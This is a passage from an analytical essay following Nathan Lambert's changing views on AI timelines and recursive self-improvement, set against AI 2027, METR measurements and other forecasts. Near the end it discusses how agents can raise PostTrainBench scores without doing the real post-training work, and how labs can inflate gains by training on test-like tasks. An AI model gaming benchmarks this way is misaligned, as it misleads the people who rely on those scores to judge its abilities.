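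Greenblatt replied that the scenario already allows for this. It assumes a 5x speedup from coding alone, where he would have guessed 3x. The larger speedups depend on AI that is better than people at all of research, including messy data work and the search for new paradigms. A company could run about 200,000 copies of such an AI at 40 times human speed on a fifth of its computing power. Research would then have to be limited by labour of every kind, not only by coding.

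He thought people without AI's help would need 3 to 10 years, not 30, to get from superhuman coders to superhuman researchers. The field had gone from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to GPT-4 in about ten years, and he thought the gap between coders and researchers was smaller. Labs could reward a model when its research idea improved a small training run, or when it correctly predicted how a run would turn out. Some research skill might also carry over from other training.

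This answers Lambert's argument as he worded it. It doesn't settle whether training on tasks with clear scores can produce good judgement about research, which Greenblatt called an open question. Lambert's dataset is also a weaker example than he suggested. His team found the benefit by measuring, without having foreseen it, and an AI that tried thousands of datasets would make more lucky finds of this kind. But it would need enough computing power to test them all, and the shortage of computing power is the best remaining reason to doubt 25x.

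### New domains and scarce computing power

Lambert's fourth argument was that reinforcement learning would spread slowly to new kinds of work. Robots, websites and laboratory equipment all need different actions, and the real world keeps changing, so a model needs retraining just to maintain its performance. He expected progress to resemble the "slow grind" of robotics and to produce a better Deep Research rather than a model that could act in any setting.

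Greenblatt answered that superhuman AI researchers could solve these problems even if people would need a long time. That assumes the scenario has already produced such researchers. A better reply is that the scenario doesn't need robots, because AI research happens on computers. But it does need a way to teach models to do long research projects, and Greenblatt conceded that whether reinforcement learning can do this is "a big unknown".

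Lambert's last argument was that labs would put research far ahead of serving users if a little more research compute brought extremely rapid progress. But Meta had used only 16,000 of its 400,000 GPUs to train Llama 3, and OpenAI was complaining that demand for its products was overloading its chips. He doubted that any lab would let AI researchers in a data centre freely use billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

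Greenblatt called this "somewhat wild" if those AI researchers were making extremely fast progress. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year. AI that sped up this decline would save more computing power than it used, and companies in a race would choose whichever route was fastest. He conceded that the way labs divide their compute is some evidence about the returns to research, but those returns could change once AI does the research.

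This is Greenblatt's strongest answer. Labs' budgets in 2025 reflected what human researchers could do with more chips, and revenue from customers also pays for the next data centre. His reply weakens Lambert's third and fourth arguments but doesn't refute them.

### How the dates moved

Lambert called speed-ups of up to 100x within a few years "very unlikely". Kokotajlo and Alexander didn't expect the scenario to come true on schedule either. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 before publication, although he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

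Over the following months, their dates moved toward Lambert's view. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2028 in April 2025 and the end of 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's as 2031 and 2035. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the group's new model, which predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because they now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. This was close to Lambert's position, though they reached it more by correcting their model than by learning from new events.

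Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

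Their main reason was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x, five months ahead of the scenario. This is strong evidence against the view that AI would contribute little to AI research by now, but weaker evidence for an explosion, because 1.7x at one company is far below 25x, and the research taste and computing power that Lambert worried about matter most between those two figures.

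The estimate also counts against his most pessimistic suggestion. He wrote that, with pretraining saturating, one could even argue that "research is actually decelerating" after the first gains from inference-time compute, though it would take years to know. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. METR's figure is more direct evidence, because progress can beat forecasts without accelerating, but neither finding fits a slowdown.

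### The mathematics of 2026

In his essay, Lambert quoted Dwarkesh Patel asking Amodei why models that had memorized nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Lambert thought the same applied to AI research. He wrote that training models on tasks people already understand was as likely to narrow their abilities as to give them something like "scientific perspective". He also doubted that a model able to solve extremely abstract mathematics would be useful even to ChatGPT's heaviest users.

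In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The remark about discoveries was therefore out of date within 19 months. The forecast that no field would see a seismic shift has also failed, at least for mathematics. Hardly anything could have proved it wrong if Lambert meant only that mathematics would still be mathematics, as software is still software.

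His reasoning allows an exception for tasks whose results can be checked. AlphaGo surpassed people because Go is a closed world with a clear result, and formal mathematics is similar, since a program can check a proof with certainty and little computation. In January 2025 he had forecast superhuman models for checkable tasks, and that forecast was more accurate than his view three months later, when he saw "no signs" that language models were on a path like AlphaGo's.

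The exception is also wider than it appears. A checker can confirm a finished proof, but it doesn't show which ideas to try, and most attempts at a famous conjecture get no reward. To prove one, a model has to find a promising approach among a huge number of possibilities. This weakens Lambert's claim that training on known problems can't lead to new ideas.

The work on these conjectures is weaker evidence about AI research. People had already chosen the conjectures and stated them exactly, whereas deciding to build GPT-3 involved choosing the problem. Testing an idea about training can also take weeks and many GPUs, and the result may be ambiguous. Mathematics shows that models can have original ideas where checking is easy, so the remaining case for Lambert's view depends mainly on how hard it is to check ideas in AI research.

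### August to October 2025

By August 2025 Lambert was also arguing with people who expected less from AI than he did. In *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, he wrote that OpenAI had set GPT-5 up to disappoint, because Sam Altman had raised money on the promise of AGI while ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. GPT-5 therefore had to be AGI and also cheap enough for the most widely used AI system in the world. Lambert still called what users were getting "phenomenal".

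The same month, in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Lambert was more optimistic than Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that models' inability to learn on the job, as a new employee does, was a major obstacle to their usefulness. Lambert replied that labs didn't need to copy the way people learn. If developers kept improving models and gave them far more context about the work, the result could look much like learning on the job.

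In April Lambert was confident that labs would learn to keep training a model while people used it. By June he was doubtful, and by August he thought progress didn't depend on it. His August view is plausible for facts and preferences, which a model can look up in its notes, but less clear for skills that people acquire through months of practice.

In October, after a conference on the future of AI, he wrote *Thoughts on The Curve*. He now expected AI to automate the work of research engineers, who build and run experiments, within years instead of decades, but he still rejected a singularity. He was close to accepting the scenario's first milestone, though with a later date. His dispute with Kokotajlo was now mostly about how much faster a lab can progress once engineering is automated but experiments are still expensive.

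## 2026: AI that helps build AI, without a fast takeoff

Lambert put rough dates on these milestones in January 2026, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *State of AI in 2026*, where he appeared with Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models. Lambert now accepted that it was fairly reasonable to define AGI as an AI that could do most digital work the way a remote employee does, and he said current models fell short of that. In 2024 he had counted GPT-4 as AGI under his own looser definition.

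Fridman brought up the milestones of *AI 2027* and asked whether Lambert's prediction was more than ten years out. Lambert said it was less than ten years for software but longer for "things like research". That puts automated research after January 2036, later than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI in January 2026.

Lambert expected AI to help build AI without causing a fast takeoff because AI is jagged, meaning excellent at some things and very bad at others. Models wrote good code for websites, for example, but did poorly at code for training models across many machines, because little public text covers it. He expected people to fill such gaps for a long time, and called research "messy and social". He still thought AI would automate a great deal of software by the end of 2026. He also thought it could soon add a feature to a product such as Slack, though he admitted he didn't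 know how bad the code inside large companies was.

Raschka had no doubt that language models would eventually solve coding the way calculators solved arithmetic, but he wondered whether people would still have to tell them what to build. He also asked whether a model specialised for one industry would count as AGI. Lambert didn't find the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence particularly useful.

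If software will be automated within ten years but research will take longer, something must prevent automated engineers from quickly producing automated researchers. Two months later, Lambert explained what he thought that obstacle was.

### Lossy self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would cause an "intelligence explosion", as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the current name for that process. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on 22 March 2026, Lambert gave three conditions for it:

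1. The loop is closed, so models can keep improving themselves and producing new models.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so each model brings a bigger improvement than the last.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency to friction.

Lambert expected AI to become central to building AI without meeting these conditions. Progress would look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, because each addition of computing power and agents would bring more waste and repetition. He called this lossy self-improvement (LSI). He repeated the complexity brake argument from his April 2025 essay and added three frictions.

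One reason Lambert did not expect a fast takeoff is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch tool lets agents work directly on GPUs toward a target such as lower test loss. Lambert expected such tools to be useful within the year, but he had argued in *Scaling realities* that lower loss need not make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning is tied more closely to specific abilities. Even so, he thought it a big leap from a model that improves at some tasks to one that gets better at designing experiments. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once.

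His historical example was AutoML. When he was a doctoral student, the field was supposed to find model designs and settings automatically, but it never changed his job. This is weak evidence about language models, which can write code and read the results, and Lambert himself expected them to do more than AutoML had.

Labs are also expanding the kinds of work they can automate. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that hire experts to build simulated workplaces, with documents, tasks and rules for scoring the results. Labs buy thousands of these to train agents, and agents increasingly help to build them. The same method could cover more of AI research, but somebody still has to write rules for scoring how good the research is, and that difficulty is a large part of Lambert's argument.

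Another friction is that people control the resources. Companies have to raise money, use some of their chips to earn revenue and decide which research gets the rest. Lambert noted that the early improvements from AI were local optimizations costing less than $1 million a day, and he still doubted that any company would give models billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Greenblatt's reply from 2025, that high enough returns would change companies' budgets, applies here too. In March Lambert conceded that this friction wasn't substantial on its own, but by September he was calling it a major factor.

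### Amdahl's law and the work that agents can't share

Lambert thought the biggest problem was diminishing returns from parallel agents. A company might have 10,000 agents in a data centre, but copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas, and people have to supervise them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but Lambert doubted that many could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day.

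He illustrated this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture:

S = 1 / ((1 - p) + p/N)

Here S is the speed-up, p is the share of the work that workers can divide among themselves, and N is the number of workers. Suppose a project takes one agent ten days, and agents can share nine days of the work but not the tenth. Then p is 0.9. Ten agents need 0.9 days for the shared work and one day for the rest, which makes them 5.3 times as fast as one. A thousand agents are 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents can be more than 10 times as fast, because the work they can't share still takes a day.

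The last day is fixed in the formula, but better AI might shorten it too. If a new model halves it, a thousand agents finish the project almost 20 times as fast as the original agent. If every generation of models halves it again, the maximum speedup keeps doubling, and Lambert's second condition for RSI could hold. A reader of Interconnects raised this objection, asking whether the friction was fixed "or just today's bottleneck".

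Lambert gave part of an answer in his March essay, where he expected AI models to run into the same problem as human managers "soon enough", so putting an AI in charge of the other agents would not remove the limit. He also named two final bottlenecks, the time needed to run experiments and the intuition of the best few researchers. A large training run takes weeks however clever its designer is, but a better designer might need fewer runs, so the first bottleneck depends partly on the second.

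He came closest to answering the objection in *Where I stand on RSI*, published on 19 September. He accepted that designing and testing experiments would soon become ten times faster, but not that forming hypotheses and building intuition would speed up as much. He argued that much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards, and that people would get only slightly better at understanding results.

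Amdahl's formula also applies to this version, with the tenfold gain in place of ten workers. If experiments take up 90% of a project, making them ten times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast. If they take up half, the project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Lambert's answer therefore works if people still have to understand the results. If models learn to form good hypotheses themselves, slow human understanding limits progress only where people insist on understanding each step before the next one.

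### What Lambert conceded

In March, Lambert predicted "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years and wrote that 2026 would feel like a huge step. AI was already automating engineering, which lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. He expected it to automate basic research next, including choosing training settings and even model architectures. He saw no similarly simple step after that, and further acceleration would require organising thousands of agents or having models discover a new paradigm, as researchers did with inference-time scaling.

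Lambert also said that progress in 2026 could cross the colloquial threshold for AGI, a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, though he expected jagged abilities to keep people arguing about whether it had. This was a large concession, since he had called predicting AGI a religion. That possibility is consistent with LSI only if the work that limits AI progress differs from most remote work. Lambert believed it does, because he thought top researchers were valuable for their intuition and ability to manage complexity.

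### Very large models again

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at cybersecurity. Its preview price was five times that of Claude Opus, Anthropic's leading model until then. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published on 9 April, Lambert guessed that Mythos had about twice as many parameters as Opus and was much less efficient to run. He cited estimates of 3 to 5 trillion parameters for models such as Opus 4.6, which would give Mythos 6 to 10 trillion. He warned readers not to treat these figures as fact.

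Lambert compared Mythos to GPT-4.5, "but actually post-trained well". He also repeated that GPT-4.5 had been ahead of its time, and clarified that he meant the infrastructure. These remarks fit his early hopes for GPT-4.5 as a base for reasoning models better than they fit his gloomier view of scaling in June 2025.

In May he wrote on Interconnects that he saw Mythos as a sign of how quickly the largest American companies were adding computing power for training and research, not as a "god model" that would beat its rivals in every field. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, at twice the price of Opus. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called the improvement astounding and wrote that it should make very clear that there were "no immediate walls" in training language models. He added that recursive self-improvement (RSI) still wasn't quite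 the right way to think about progress.

In March he had found another big step by language models "hard to imagine", so Fable 5 exceeded at least what he could picture. He didn't associate it with any single breakthrough and repeated the common view that Anthropic had improved every part of the process. That would fit LSI, in which AI helps with many small improvements. Anthropic had not disclosed the model's size or training recipe, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a larger model.

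### Shorter forecasts from people who share his premises

Lambert reconsidered his timelines again after listening to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with three researchers. He agreed with most of their views on current methods, which can solve problems that people know how to state but don't generalize well to harder, unfamiliar ones. In *Where I stand on RSI* he wrote that the dates they predicted surprised him, and he included a summary of them that he had GPT-6 Astra write.

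| Ability | Charlie O'Neill | Beren Millidge | John Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-in remote worker for ordinary office work | 1 year with direct access to software, 2 years through a browser | 3 years, with 80–90% coverage sooner | 1 year for an "okay" version |
| AI researchers ten times as productive | 5–10 years | Finds 2 years plausible | 2 years |
| AI better than top experts at all computer work | 5–10 years | 5 years in fields that labs focus on | 3–4 years |

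Evidently, someone can doubt how well models generalize without predicting dates as late as Lambert's in January. O'Neill's view on research is the closest to Lambert's, and his reason is similar. He thinks the bottleneck is absorbing information and choosing the next experiment.

Lambert replied that these categories describe human jobs, whereas AI has a different mix of strengths. He expected AI to spread through a job slowly and leave a long tail of tasks undone, without crossing a clear threshold. This uneven progress is a good reason to forecast specific tasks instead of whole jobs. But the long tail may not slow AI research much if the unfinished tasks are rare or easy for people.

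Lambert felt closest to a prediction by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who expects no superintelligence within eight years (before late 2034), but enough progress to make people feel that those who predicted it were right. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives two other forecasts. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%.

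Lambert wrote that "foundational, imagination-based AI breakthroughs" would make him change his view of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture a month later. That proof arguably took imagination, but Lambert had already described progress in mathematics as an exception. A new training paradigm invented by an AI would be a much clearer example of such a breakthrough.

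### Is progress linear?

In March, Lambert didn't name the quantity he expected to grow linearly, and Amdahl's law doesn't specify one. If progress was already exponential and AI makes research ten times faster, progress stays exponential with a shorter doubling time.

The scaling laws give a better reason to expect linear progress. Because returns to compute diminish, a lab may need exponentially growing resources to keep improving at the same rate. In September Lambert described AI as "a tool to sustain progress" while costs rise exponentially.

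The best-known measure of AI progress, METR's time horizon, is growing exponentially rather than linearly. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The leading model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

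Lambert's arithmetic from 2024 shows how the same progress could be linear on another scale. If a model's errors are independent and each step is 99% reliable, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the task length, so doubling task length every 3.6 months, or increasing it about tenfold a year, amounts to adding one "nine" of reliability each year. But employers pay for finished work, so task length is the more natural measure, and by that measure his forecast has so far been wrong.

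RSI should also make the doubling time keep shrinking. METR had put it at about seven months in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), so it has roughly halved. AI's help with research could explain this, but so could faster growth in spending on chips and reinforcement learning. The tasks are also mostly software problems with checkable answers, where Lambert always expected the fastest progress. Even so, METR found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score and usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimization. Both findings make it harder to argue that automated research will stay narrow.

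Salvaggio reports that in May Anthropic credited Claude with writing 80% of the code merged into the company's software. That share is weak evidence of how fast research moves. If coding took 30% of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would go only about 1.4 times as fast. The share also doesn't show who decided what to build, or whether anyone would have written the code by hand.

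METR's separate estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is closer to what Lambert was forecasting. However, Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before selling shares to the public, and it redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. A single doubling also can't distinguish LSI from the early stages of RSI, because either could produce one. Lambert expected better engineering to raise the pace of experiments by a fixed amount, whereas RSI requires further increases, each larger than the last.

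Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads the insights team at Epoch AI, was similarly cautious in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, a podcast Lambert released on 22 September. Denain was most struck by an OpenAI chart showing researchers' spending on its coding agent, Codex, doubling every month. He took it as some evidence that they found the agent valuable, but not as strong evidence of a software intelligence explosion within six months. Some of the growth might also have come from researchers switching from ChatGPT to Codex. In his September essay, Lambert similarly warned against mistaking the results of running thousands more agents for RSI.

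PostTrainBench tests AI research more directly. It gives an AI agent one GPU and ten hours to post-train a small pretrained model, then scores the agent by the model's results on set benchmarks. Lambert called it the most relevant benchmark available but expected its scores to become distorted very quickly. In his experience, more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent can raise one score on a small model without doing most of that work.

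He returned to the problem in October, in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writing that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." As in 2025, he attributed many gains to training on tasks that closely resemble the tests. If labs prepare agents for PostTrainBench in this way, its scores could rise sharply without AI becoming much better at research. But this objection also means that no PostTrainBench score could count against Lambert's view. A fairer test would have agents post-train a large, general-purpose model, which judges would then evaluate on tasks they chose after training finished.
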